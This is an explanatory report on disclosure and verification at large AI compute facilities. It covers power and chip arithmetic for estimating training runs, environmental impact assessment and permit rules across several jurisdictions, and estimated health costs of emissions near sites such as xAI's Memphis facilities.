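# Disclosure requirements for compute facilities and verification of where training compute runs

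## What a large compute facility is, and who needs information about it

A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses networked computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. A compute facility is a data centre, or a campus of data centres, large enough to train or run advanced AI models. The largest now need as much electricity as a mid-sized city, and some generate it themselves by burning gas.

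There are two debates about these facilities. One is about how a site affects the power supply, water and air of people who live nearby. The other is about rules or treaties on training powerful AI models, which some governments want and would have to check at the sites that house the chips. The main issues in both are disclosure (what an operator must report, and to whom) and verification (getting evidence that a statement about a facility is true without relying on the word of whoever made it).

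### The parts of a facility

Most of the computing happens on specialised chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia or custom designs from Google and Amazon. The chips sit in tall metal cabinets called racks. According to Nvidia, its current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, holds 72 GPUs and 36 conventional processors and has a power rating of 227 kilowatts.

Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. Liquid or air carries the heat away from the chips to large fan units on the roof or beside the building. Some sites use cooling towers, which evaporate water. Others use chillers or dry coolers, which blow air over closed pipes. Cooling with water tends to take less electricity than cooling with air, but it uses more water (Curtin 2026, *Data Center Resource Consumption, Policy Priorities, and Regulatory Intervention*).

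OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, is an example of a large compute facility. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), a profile by a research group that tracks AI data centres, describes eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment. The first holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Two substations step down the high-voltage electricity from the grid, and the site also has a gas-fired power plant. The first building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation, and Epoch AI puts the cost of the campus at $31 billion.

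Most data centres also keep diesel generators in case the main supply fails. A few use gas turbines as their main supply. One is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of xAI's two Memphis sites, the facility had no utility power in May 2026. Its electricity came from about 59 turbines, with roughly 1,300 MW of capacity, at a former power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

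Colossus 2 is also the largest known site. Epoch AI puts its computing equipment at 1,246 MW, ahead of Amazon's New Carlisle campus (1,037 MW), which Anthropic uses, and Abilene (824 MW). For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Such rankings change quickly. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first, with Colossus 2 at 946 MW. It also projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW by 2028. The record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

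### The units

IT load is the electric power that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. All the megawatt figures above for computing equipment are IT load capacities. Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and 1.44 for large data centres in a survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body. Cooling needs more power on hot afternoons than a yearly average reflects, so Epoch AI uses a "peak PUE" for those times, by default 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for all other operators.

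Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of energy used by its computing equipment. According to Curtin's article, American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023 and used 183 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024. Dividing these totals gives a rough average of 0.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of all electricity, or about half a litre per kilowatt-hour of computing if the typical PUE is 1.44. The totals come from different years, and WUE varies widely between sites that evaporate water and sites that do not.

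A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparisons, can perform 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP per second when each number uses 8 bits (binary digits), and half as many at 16 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to process. As far as Epoch AI knows, most training of the most advanced models now uses 8 bits.

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, and inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The compute used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. How facilities divide their time between training and inference is much less clear. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier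 AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites a McKinsey projection that inference will need more energy than training from 2027. The International Energy Agency thinks this has already happened, while a 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute found the trend unclear. The uncertainty matters for verification because the same chips can do either job, in the same building and on the same power supply.

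### Who asks, and what they need to know

Residents, local councils, utilities and health officials ask about a facility's effects on the surrounding area. A utility needs to know how much power a site will draw at its peak, and from what date, because it has to build for that peak and may pass the cost on to other customers. According to figures Curtin collects, data centres took about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2023. A council weighing a promise of tax revenue needs to know how much water the site will take and from which source. Curtin describes Beverly Morris, a retired woman outside Atlanta who says her water pressure fell after Meta built a data centre about 400 yards from her home. Meta tested the water quality and reported nothing abnormal. Without figures for the site's own water consumption and for the groundwater around it, neither Morris nor the county can determine why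 the pressure fell. One of the few data centres with well-documented water use is a National Security Agency facility in Utah, whose local water supplier released the bill.

The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 over air pollution from its turbines at Southaven. It alleges that the company installed at least 27 turbines without permits and that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, each year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The state regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they sat on trailers. In October 2026 a federal judge rejected that reading of the law and let the case go ahead. In the meantime, neighbours could not be sure how many turbines there were. The regulator later confirmed 46, while Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May.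 The counts differ partly because xAI was still adding turbines that spring.

Regulators and possible treaty partners instead want to know where the chips are, who controls them and what they compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, says outsiders could verify the total number of chips in use, their energy consumption and their location, as well as how developers use data in training and whether AI systems follow declared protocols. The board argues for starting with hardware because frontier training needs very large amounts of compute, the equipment is bulky enough to detect, and chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that a government can count and restrict. It adds that self-reporting by developers does not replace outside verification.

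Governments also care about location for security reasons. Brookings lists the theft of trained models, the legal powers of the host country, and physical attack. In March 2026, for example, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East. Brookings also points out that training depends far less on location than inference does, because no user is waiting for a quick answer. A company can therefore put a training site wherever it can get power and permission fastest. The UN board warns that developers could escape some controls by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

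### From megawatts to a training run

The two groups want different information, but a site's IT load is useful to both. An operator might disclose only that figure, for example 100 MW.

Dividing a site's power by the power each installed chip needs, including its share of the server, network and storage around it, gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) estimates that xAI's older Memphis site has the computing capacity of 276,000 H100s on 340 MW, or about 1.23 kilowatts each. At that rate, a 100 MW site supports about 81,000 H100s. Each can perform just under 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, so the 100 MW site's theoretical peak is 8.0 × 10^19. Real training falls well short of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, the site performs 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, or 2.8 × 10^24 per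 day.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a size that lawmakers have used as a threshold for special duties, would then take 36 days. Colossus 1 contains some newer and more efficient chips, which flatters the figure. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip the answer is 41 days, so "about 40 days" is a fair summary for hardware of the H100's generation. In general:

days = size of run ÷ (IT load ÷ power per chip × peak speed × utilisation × 86,400 seconds)

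Newer chips shorten the run. The table repeats the sum for 100 MW at 40% utilisation.

| Chip, and source of the power figure | Chips in 100 MW | Days at 16 bits | Days at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class (Epoch AI, Colossus 1) | 81,000 | 36 | 18 |
| GB200 (Epoch AI, Abilene) | 48,500 | 24 | 12 |
| Rubin (NVIDIA's plan for a 100 MW site) | 40,000 | 18 | 4 |
| Rubin (NVIDIA's full rack rating) | 32,000 | 23 | 5 |

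The third row is probably optimistic, because NVIDIA presents that density as an illustrative scenario for inference, with a PUE of 1.1, and testing is still in progress. The fourth row instead gives every chip its full share of the 227-kilowatt rack rating, about 3.2 kilowatts, but leaves out equipment outside the racks. Either way, the same 100 MW can mean 36 days or 4, depending on the chip and the number format. A regulator who knows only the megawatts can estimate the order of magnitude, but needs the chip model for a more precise estimate.

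The largest sites could reach the threshold quickly. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2 at the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, enough to complete 10^26 FLOP in two days at 16 bits if the whole site works on one run. It is rarely safe to assume that. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, that it was training its Grok-5 model at Colossus 2 and also renting about 325,000 GPUs across its two Memphis sites to Anthropic. The calculation gives the shortest time in which a site could finish a run, but it is much harder to establish whether anyone did so.

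Neighbours can use the same 100 MW figure to estimate the facility's local effects. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the utility must be ready to supply 120 to 140 MW on a hot day. If the equipment draws 70% of its capacity on average, it uses about 610 million kilowatt-hours a year. At half a litre of water per kilowatt-hour, the site consumes about 300 million litres a year, though it would consume far less with dry coolers. If turbines supply the power, health officials can also estimate emissions if they know the turbine model and hours of operation.

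### How the evidence can go wrong

Everything above depends on the source of the 100 MW figure. A forecast, such as a permit application, describes a plan that can change. Colossus 1 originally had a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs later showed 35. Plans can also shrink, as when OpenAI ​meant to expand Abilene to 2,100 MW and then directed that capacity to other locations.

An operator knows the most about its own facility and has the most to gain from reporting a flattering figure. Even an honest report can mislead through its choice of terms. SpaceX told investors that its two Memphis sites provide about 1.0 gigawatt of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) interprets that phrase as the AI servers alone, which by Epoch AI's formula leaves out about an eighth of the IT load.

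Outside observers can measure a facility without relying on the operator's candour, but they need a model to infer what they can't see from what they can. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. It now expects 80% of its estimates of IT load to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Applying that factor to the H100 example gives a range of 26 to 50 days, instead of 36 days.

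Inspectors can count the chips in a facility's racks, but only at sites they know about and may enter. The count covers only the day of the visit, and inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it spent the last month training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

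## Forecasts filed before construction: impact assessments and permits

The first figures about a compute facility usually come from its developer, who has to forecast the site's effects to get permission to build. Some of these forecasts are part of an environmental impact assessment (EIA), a study of a project's likely effects that the public can read and comment on before an authority approves the project. Others are in applications for permits to pollute the air, draw water or change the use of land. The forecasts come early enough to change the design, but they describe a facility that does not exist yet, and the company that files them wants it approved.

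### How an assessment works

In the EU the procedure comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011), which they amended in 2014. A large project goes through up to seven steps:

1. The authority screens the project, which means deciding whether it needs a full assessment. Size, location and likely effects all count.
2. If it does, the developer can ask for a scoping opinion, in which the authority lists what the study must cover. For a data centre that might include exhaust from backup generators and noise from cooling fans.
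3. The developer's consultants describe the baseline, the state of the area without the project: how clean the air is, how much water the aquifer holds, how quiet the nights are.
4. They describe the alternatives that the developer considered, such as another site or dry coolers in place of cooling towers, and the reasons for its choice.
5. They forecast the project's effects and add them to those of other existing and approved projects. These cumulative effects matter for data centres, which tend to cluster. Taking 2% of a river's summer flow may be harmless until five sites do it.
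6. The authority publishes the report and consults other agencies and the public, who get at least 30 days.
7. The authority gives a reasoned conclusion and decides. It can attach conditions, such as a limit on generator hours.

The developer pays for the study and picks the consultants, so a lot depends on whether the authority has the staff to question their figures.

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, follows similar steps but binds federal agencies, not developers. An agency can apply a categorical exclusion, which waives the study for types of action that normally do little harm. Otherwise it writes a short environmental assessment or, if it expects significant effects, a full environmental impact statement. The agency must study the harm but may still approve the project. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which covers state and local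 agencies, is stricter because it makes them require feasible measures to reduce any significant harm they find.

### When a data centre needs one

Under the EU directive, projects in Annex I always need an assessment, while authorities screen those in Annex II to decide whether they need one. Neither annex names data centres, but they fall under two general entries in Annex II, "industrial estate development projects" and "urban development projects", the second of which also covers shopping centres and car parks. The UK kept this system after leaving the EU, and British developers usually file data centres as industrial estates. Scotland screens such projects above half a hectare, and England screens them above five hectares in most places. Both thresholds are based on land area, which is a poor guide to a data centre's power demand, since one occupying a few hectares can draw 100 MW.

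For other heavy industry, the European Parliament and Council chose thresholds that more directly measure the source of the harm. A waste water plant needs an assessment if it can serve the equivalent of more than 150,000 people, a gas field if it yields more than 500,000 cubic metres a day, and a thermal power station if its heat output is at least 300 MW. An integrated chemical works needs an assessment at any size.

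The Abilene campus in Texas, with 824 MW of computing equipment, would draw about 990 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2. Even an excellent gas plant turns only about 60% of its heat into electricity, so a power station for Abilene would produce 1,650 MW of heat, more than five times the EU threshold for a full assessment. In Europe, the power station would need that assessment, while the campus would only need screening.

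Backup generators can make the assessment compulsory. A site with 100 MW of computing equipment might install enough diesel engines to supply 130 MW. At 40% efficiency they would produce 325 MW of heat, which is just over the threshold if the authority counts all the engines as one combustion plant.

In the US, a private data centre on private land, with grid power and state permits, normally needs no review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). NEPA applies only when a federal agency is substantially involved, for instance by leasing land, lending money, granting a right of way or permitting the developer to fill wetlands. Congress exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act, so even an air permit from the federal Environmental Protection Agency does not trigger NEPA. The four Department of Energy sites that the government offered for AI data centres in July 2025 are on federal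 land, so NEPA applies there.

California's law applies much more widely because it covers any private project over which a city or county has discretion. It does not apply where officials only check a plan against fixed standards, and agencies can use categorical exemptions for routine kinds of project. A 2026 bill, SB 887, would confirm that data centres cannot use these exemptions, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *California bills and federal actions focus on data center water* (2026). The bill would also provide faster court review for projects that meet clean energy and water standards.

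| Rule | Data centre | Power station | Chemical works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU impact assessment | Screening only | Compulsory from 300 MW of heat | Compulsory for integrated works |
| US federal air permit for a major new source, where the air meets federal standards | From 250 tons of a pollutant a year | From 100 tons for large steam plants | From 100 tons |
| California | CEQA review, usually by the city or county | State licence from 50 MW | CEQA review, usually by the city or county |

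### What permit files add

Sites that don't undergo an impact assessment still need permits, and permit files are often more specific than assessments. An air permit application usually lists each generator or turbine with its model, capacity, fuel, expected hours and emissions. Water permits give the source and the maximum withdrawal, and discharge permits give the volume and temperature of the discharged water. A zoning file includes a site plan showing the substation, cooling plant and floor area, and often includes a noise study.

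An outsider can estimate a facility's IT load from the backup generators listed in its permit application. Suppose an application lists 60 diesel generators of 3 MW each, or 180 MW in total. If one in five is a spare, the site needs 144 MW at its peak. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.3 gives about 110 MW of computing equipment. This estimate depends heavily on the share of spares, which the application may not state. It would be 138 MW with no spares and 69 MW with one spare for every working generator.

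The same 60 generators also show how a developer can stay below a threshold. At 6 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, roughly the American limit for large emergency engines, they emit 1.2 tons an hour when all of them run. The EPA usually assumes 500 hours a year for emergency engines, which gives about 595 tons and makes the site a major source. If the developer accepts a legal limit of 200 hours, the total falls to 238 tons and the site qualifies for a simpler permit. This is legitimate and benefits neighbours, but only if the operator keeps to the limit in future, so somebody has to check the hours. Permits can also lag behind construction, as they did with the Memphis turbines.

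California's Energy Commission licenses thermal power plants of 50 MW or more, and it treats a data centre's backup generators as such a plant. It can exempt plants of up to 100 MW from the full licence after a CEQA review. Several developers in Silicon Valley have applied for this exemption with backup capacity just under 100 MW.

### Building in phases

Developers can also reduce what an authority must assess by splitting a project. If a developer applies for one building at a time, each may look modest, and the cumulative effect of the campus may never be studied. European lawyers call this salami slicing, and American lawyers call it segmentation or, in California, piecemealing. The law forbids it in principle, but it is hard to tell an artificial split from a plan that really is uncertain.

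Apple's master plan for Athenry, in the west of Ireland, had eight data halls, but in 2015 the company applied to build only the first. Objectors argued that the national planning board should have assessed all eight. The board approved the hall in 2016, and the courts upheld its decision. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the board had to consider the later halls only as far as was practically possible, since Apple had not yet applied for them. By then Apple had abandoned the site, blaming delays in the approval process. Supporters of faster approval can cite the loss of the investment after three years of appeals, while opponents can cite the fact that the board never had to assess the full campus.

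American law has recently moved towards narrower studies. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the US Supreme Court held that NEPA does not require an agency to study the effects of separate projects that the railway might lead to. By that reasoning, an agency reviewing a power line to a data centre could leave the data centre's effects out of its study.

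### Two challenges in court

The UK's first legal challenge to a hyperscale (very large) data centre concerned a 90 MW facility that the developer Greystoke wanted to build in Iver, a village west of London. The site, Woodlands Park, is a landfill in the Green Belt, where planning policy restricts building. The local authorities refused the scheme twice, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. In July 2025 the government overruled Buckinghamshire Council. Foxglove (2026), the non-profit that sued together with the charity Global Action Plan, pointed out that the government's decision letter had just one paragraph on the facility's power use and environmental impact.

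The scheme never had a full assessment. Burges Salmon, another law firm, explains that it passed screening because certain measures were supposed to limit the harm, but nothing in the planning permission obliged Greystoke to take them. In January 2026 the government admitted a "serious logical error" and accepted that the court should quash the permission, but Greystoke went on contesting the case, according to the claimants' solicitors, Leigh Day (2026). Foxglove's *Government concedes Woodlands data centre case!* (2026) reports that Greystoke gave way in April and agreed to make the measures binding through a contract with the council. In June the planning consultancy Turley, in *EIA and data centres* (2026), still expected a court to quash the permission later in the year. Turley attributes the screening error to the council, and Burges Salmon to the minister.

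So the campaigners had won a binding promise but not yet an assessment. Gowling WLG calls the concession "a procedural capitulation, not a policy U‑turn", and that seems right. The screening rules have not changed, although a developer who relies on green promises to avoid an assessment must now expect to put them in a contract. Iver may not be the only site with this problem. Computer Weekly reports that Angela Rayner, then the responsible minister, approved three data centres on green belt land without an assessment.

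A Chilean court examined the forecast for a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. The facility would have drawn up to 169 litres of water per second, or 5.3 billion litres a year at that rate. Chile's environmental authority approved the project in 2020, but in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval and required the assessment to account for the effect of climate change on the aquifer. The assessment's baseline had assumed that the water supply would stay the same, although the region was drying. That September, Google announced that it would start again with an air-cooled design. This is probably the best outcome an assessment can have, but it came more than four years after the approval, and only because residents and the court pressed for it.

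### The push for faster approval

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed deadlines for every stage of an environmental assessment. Its *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) would give authorities 60 days for screening, 30 for the scoping opinion, 30 to confirm that the file is complete and 90 for the conclusion. Public consultation would last between 30 and 90 days. The current directive has the same minimum but no maximum. Without extensions, the stages would take at most 300 days in total, not counting the time the developer needs to write its report. Authorities could extend deadlines by 30 days in exceptional cases.

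The proposal lists data centres and AI "gigafactories" among the strategic sectors that would get a faster procedure. The Commission argues that data centre permits in Europe take too long and that different national rules create uncertainty. It says in its press release, *Promoting sustainable growth with simpler and smarter environmental legislation* (2025), that the package reduces paperwork while keeping the EU's environmental goals. The package also changes the requirements for backup generators at large data centres, according to the law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026).

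One part of the proposal would clearly improve disclosure. A year after the law takes effect, every member state would have to publish assessment reports, screening decisions and monitoring data on one central website. Residents would no longer have to know which council office to ask for them. Business secrets would remain protected.

Critics mostly dispute the Commission's account of what causes delays. *Call for caution* (2026), an unsigned briefing to member states, cites the Commission's own 2024 study of the EIA directive, which found that delays come mainly from a lack of staff, expertise and resources. *Better, faster, stronger* (2026), from ECOS, an environmental group that works on technical standards, adds that incomplete or poor applications are a leading cause. The Commission partly agrees. Its proposal cites a lack of administrative capacity and tells member states to employ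 enough qualified people, but it does not say who will pay for them. Without extra staff, authorities may meet a deadline by asking fewer questions. According to Agence Europe, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file also opposed rigid limits and a special regime for strategic projects.

Campaigners quoted by Euronews (2026) object that measures designed to speed up renewable energy now help polluting infrastructure, and large data centres are among their concerns. *Reckless Risk-taking*, by the environmental law group ClientEarth, warns of avoidable and irreversible harm.

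For compute facilities, three other clauses probably matter more than the 90-day cap on consultation. The first covers extensions of existing projects. Authorities would only screen an extension, within 45 days, and would require an assessment only if it involved major works with risks similar to or greater than those of the original project. A campus that opened with 400 MW and then added 100 MW four times could double in size without a second assessment, because no single addition would match the original.

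A second clause lets developers use environmental data up to five years old if no newer data exists and conditions have not changed substantially. Compute facilities are growing so quickly that old data on cumulative effects could leave out most of a local boom.

The third clause would allow member states to bar court arguments that nobody raised during the administrative stage, if the information was available then. The claimants' solicitor in the Iver case says only a "scrupulous analysis" of the application uncovered the error. Residents who lack lawyers at the planning stage might find such a mistake too late to raise it in court.

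The text may still change, because Parliament and the member states now have to negotiate the final law. In September 2026 the member states agreed on longer time limits, a closed list of strategic projects and a revised clause on court arguments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). The European Parliament adopted its position on 25 November by 367 votes to 268, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Parlament befürwortet Lockerung von Umweltvorgaben* (2026). Johansson's *EU-parlamentet röstade för uppluckring av naturskyddet* (2026) reports that the conservative EPP group had unexpectedly abandoned a centrist compromise.

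The US government has moved in the same direction. A July 2025 executive order covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI. It directs agencies to identify categorical exclusions for them and to presume that federal aid below half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. By contrast, *Transparency*, a guide from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, proposes that the law treat every data centre as a major federal action, so that each one needs a full impact statement. That would close the gap between private and federal land, but it would also require a study for small server buildings whose effects hardly differ from those of a warehouse. Such studies are hard to justify if staff shortages already cause the delays. A megawatt threshold would fit better, and AI Now itself suggests 20 MW for reviews by US states.

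### What a developer should submit, and what it can know

AI Now and Turley have both published lists of what an application should contain. Although they come from opposite sides (Turley advises developers), their lists cover most of the same physical effects. The table combines the two lists, and the last column is an estimate of what a developer could honestly state before it has a tenant.

| Subject | What the application should state | What the developer can state without a tenant |
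|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Total demand, monthly use, new infrastructure and who builds it | The maximum, from its grid connection |
| Water | Maximum demand, monthly use, sources, plans to save water | A maximum for the thirstiest cooling system it might install |
| Backup power | Type and scale of generators, flues, emissions | A worst case |
| Noise | A study that covers cooling plant and generators | Little, until it settles the layout |
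| Companies | Developer, shell companies, operator, financiers | Only those already involved |
| Money and jobs | Tax breaks, temporary and permanent jobs | Tax breaks and a rough number of jobs |

Some developers apply before they have a tenant. AI Now thinks cities should reject any application if the developer cannot account for the site's projected resource use. Officials in Mooresville, North Carolina, refused to support a $30 billion project because they did not know which company was behind it. Non-disclosure agreements can also keep officials from learning who the tenant is, even when the developer knows.

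Turley's answer is for the developer to set upper limits on the building's height, power, water and noise as assumptions, and for the consultants to assess the worst case within them. This protects neighbours as long as the limits become binding conditions. Turley warns against limits so loose that an operator could later run the site more intensively than anyone had assessed. The method is also imprecise. Water use, for example, depends heavily on the cooling system, which the future tenant will choose. A water company can use the worst case to prepare, but it is a poor forecast of actual water use.

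Neither list covers which chips the building will hold or whether they will train models. A council has little reason to ask, since a megawatt of training and a megawatt of inference make similar demands on the local grid. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to verify limits on training, because power capacity alone gives only a rough idea of how fast a site could finish a run. A verifier can therefore learn from a planning file, often years in advance, that a large facility is coming, where it will be and roughly how much power it will have, but not what it will compute.

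### Comparing forecasts with operation

In most cases nobody systematically checks whether a forecast came true. The EU directive requires monitoring of significant harmful effects, but only for projects that went through a full assessment. CEQA requires agencies to monitor whether developers carry out the measures they promised, which is different from checking the forecast. NEPA imposes no general duty to check forecasts afterwards. A data centre that is screened out of a full assessment may have no detailed forecast to check, and the actual figures are often not public.

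Evidence from other kinds of project is old and suggests that forecasts are often inaccurate. Ralf Buckley (1991), in *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, compared testable, quantified predictions with later monitoring data. Their average accuracy was 44%, and 33% where the impact was worse than predicted. Few predictions were precise enough to test. Forecasts for data centres may be more accurate for electricity, because the grid connection limits how much a site can draw, and less accurate for water, because its use depends on the weather, the workload and the tenant's equipment.

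Some proposals would make comparing forecast and actual use part of the permit. AI Now wants monthly electricity figures, including whether a site exceeds the capacity in its "will serve" letter, the utility's written commitment to supply it. DLA Piper describes a California bill, AB 2619, that would require operators to disclose a site's projected water use under penalty of perjury before getting a business licence, then report the site's actual use at each renewal. The bill had passed one committee by May 2026, but its prospects were uncertain because Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a similar one in October 2025.

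A second bill, AB 1577, would require sites of 500 kilowatts or more to report energy data monthly and to include the same data in applications for local permits. But the state would publish the monthly figures only as anonymous totals. A resident could therefore read a named site's forecast in the permit file but could not look up its actual energy use.

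## Measured and modelled effects on air, water and health near the sites

Once a compute facility is running, researchers can check the forecasts in its permit file against measurements. They can measure the pollution in its exhaust, and sometimes in the air nearby, but almost never the illness that pollution causes. A few extra deaths a year among millions of people do not stand out in death records, so researchers have to calculate them.

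### How researchers estimate harm to health

The calculation has four steps:

1. An emission inventory lists the sources of pollution, which may be backup generators, turbines or the power stations that supply the site through the grid. Researchers multiply the electricity each source generates by the pollution it emits per megawatt-hour. That rate comes from the manufacturer or from a stack test, in which technicians sample the exhaust of a running machine.
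2. A dispersion model calculates where the wind carries the pollution and what it turns into. Nitrogen oxides, for instance, partly turn into fine particles (PM2.5), which can reach deep into the lungs.
3. A response rate links exposure to illness or death. It comes from studies that follow large groups of people for years.
4. A money value converts the result into dollars. American estimates use about $11 million or more per death, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives.

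For deaths, steps 2 and 3 come down to one multiplication:

deaths per year = people exposed × normal death rate × added risk per microgram × added micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air

Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, estimate that gas turbines without modern exhaust controls in Southaven, Mississippi, emit about 0.46 kg of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour. At that rate, a 100 MW site that used 610,000 megawatt-hours a year, all from such turbines, would emit about 280 tonnes a year. Suppose these emissions add 0.001 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre to the air that 10 million people breathe, 1% of those people die in a normal year, and each extra microgram per cubic metre raises the death rate by 0.6%. The emissions would then cause 10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.006 × 0.001, or 0.6, extra deaths a year, valued at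 about $6.6 million.

The added 0.001 micrograms is one nine-thousandth of the US annual limit, far too little for a monitor to detect, so nobody can confirm such an estimate by sampling the air downwind. An independent assessor can only check the estimate's inputs, especially the emissions.

### National estimates

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) made the first widely cited estimate of health costs for the whole US industry. It covered backup generators, grid power and chip factories, and used COBRA, a free EPA screening tool that estimates how pollution emitted in one county affects the air in every other. Its best-known result was a projected health cost of more than $20 billion a year by 2030, with about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. That would be double the health cost of American coal-based steelmaking.

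Han and colleagues have since revised the paper and retitled it *Health-Informed Computing*. Its baseline for 2023 is 433 deaths (range 320 to 546) and $6.7 billion in health costs, about 1.3% of the health cost of all stationary fuel burning in the US. For 2028 it projects $11.7 billion if data centres grow slowly and $20.9 billion if they grow fast. The $20 billion figure therefore now depends on the high-growth scenario, in which data centres use more than three times as much electricity as in 2023. Han and colleagues call their results a first-order approximation, partly because COBRA's emission data reflects the regulations of May 2018.

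Grid power accounts for 92% of the 2023 total. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. Qiang and colleagues compared the Southaven turbines with grid power and found that the turbines' nitrogen oxides do about 3.6 times as much damage per megawatt-hour as the grid's. But the totals are about equal once sulphur dioxide and directly emitted particles are included, because the grid still includes coal. A facility that generates no power on site can therefore do as much harm as one with dozens of turbines, but the harm falls on people who live elsewhere.

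The estimate for backup generators is much weaker because it lacks data on operating hours. Permits in northern Virginia allow data centre generators to emit about 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Han and colleagues assumed that actual emissions were 10% of that, which gives an estimate of 13 to 19 deaths and $220–300 million in costs a year. If the generators emitted as much as their permits allow, the cost would be ten times as high.

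Death rates per tonne estimated for one place also don't apply well to another. The Virginia estimate works out to about 14 deaths per 1,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides, and Qiang and colleagues' estimate for Southaven to 2.3. Part of the gap is probably real, since more people live downwind of northern Virginia. The method also contributes, because COBRA includes ozone and the particles that generators emit directly.

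### Why the location of a training run matters

Han and colleagues also estimated the health cost of one large training run at 13 possible sites. They based the estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1 models, which took 39.3 million GPU-hours to train. At 700 watts per GPU and a PUE of 1.08, that is about 30 million kilowatt-hours of electricity. This figure is probably low because it excludes the servers' other components.

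| Site | Health cost of the run | Share of the electricity bill |
|---|---|---|
| Prineville, Oregon | $0.23 million | 10% |
| Fort Worth, Texas | $0.51 million | 26% |
| Sarpy, Nebraska | $1.54 million | 68% |
| New Albany, Ohio | $1.61 million | 77% |
| Altoona, Iowa | $2.51 million | 122% |

The run uses the same amount of electricity at every location, but the power stations supplying it and the people living downwind differ. Emissions alone don't explain the ranking, since the Nebraska run would emit more nitrogen oxides and sulphur dioxide than the Iowa run but have a health cost a million dollars lower. Carbon emissions aren't a reliable guide to health costs either. Across a technology company's data centre locations, those with lower carbon emissions tended, if anything, to have slightly higher health costs.

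The 36-day run of 10^26 FLOP in the earlier 100 MW example would use about 86 million kilowatt-hours. At Han and colleagues' rates, the harm would come to about $0.7 million in Oregon and $7 million in Iowa. Both sums are small compared with the price of the chips, but a developer could avoid most of the harm by choosing Oregon over Iowa.

None of this is an estimate for the real Llama 3.1 training run, because Meta has not published how it divided the work between sites or how much it used backup generators. An assessor would need to know where and when the run took place and what powered it. Anyone verifying a limit on training would also ask for the location and dates.

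### xAI in Memphis

The most closely studied local case is xAI's. When the company opened Colossus 1 in southwest Memphis in September 2024, the city utility could offer only 50 MW, a third of what xAI wanted. According to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, xAI brought in 35 gas turbines totalling 421 MW, enough to emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. None had a permit. In April 2025 the mayor said only 15 were in use, but thermal images showed heat coming from 33. The county later approved 15 permanent turbines with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which passes the exhaust and ammonia over a catalyst to remove most of the nitrogen oxides.

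Residents of Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood about 4 km east of the site, reported a smell of gas and worse asthma. Their accounts are a good reason to investigate but cannot establish the cause, because the area already had heavy industry and high asthma rates. The neighbourhoods closest to the site had no permanent air monitor, so three groups tried to provide the missing air-quality data.

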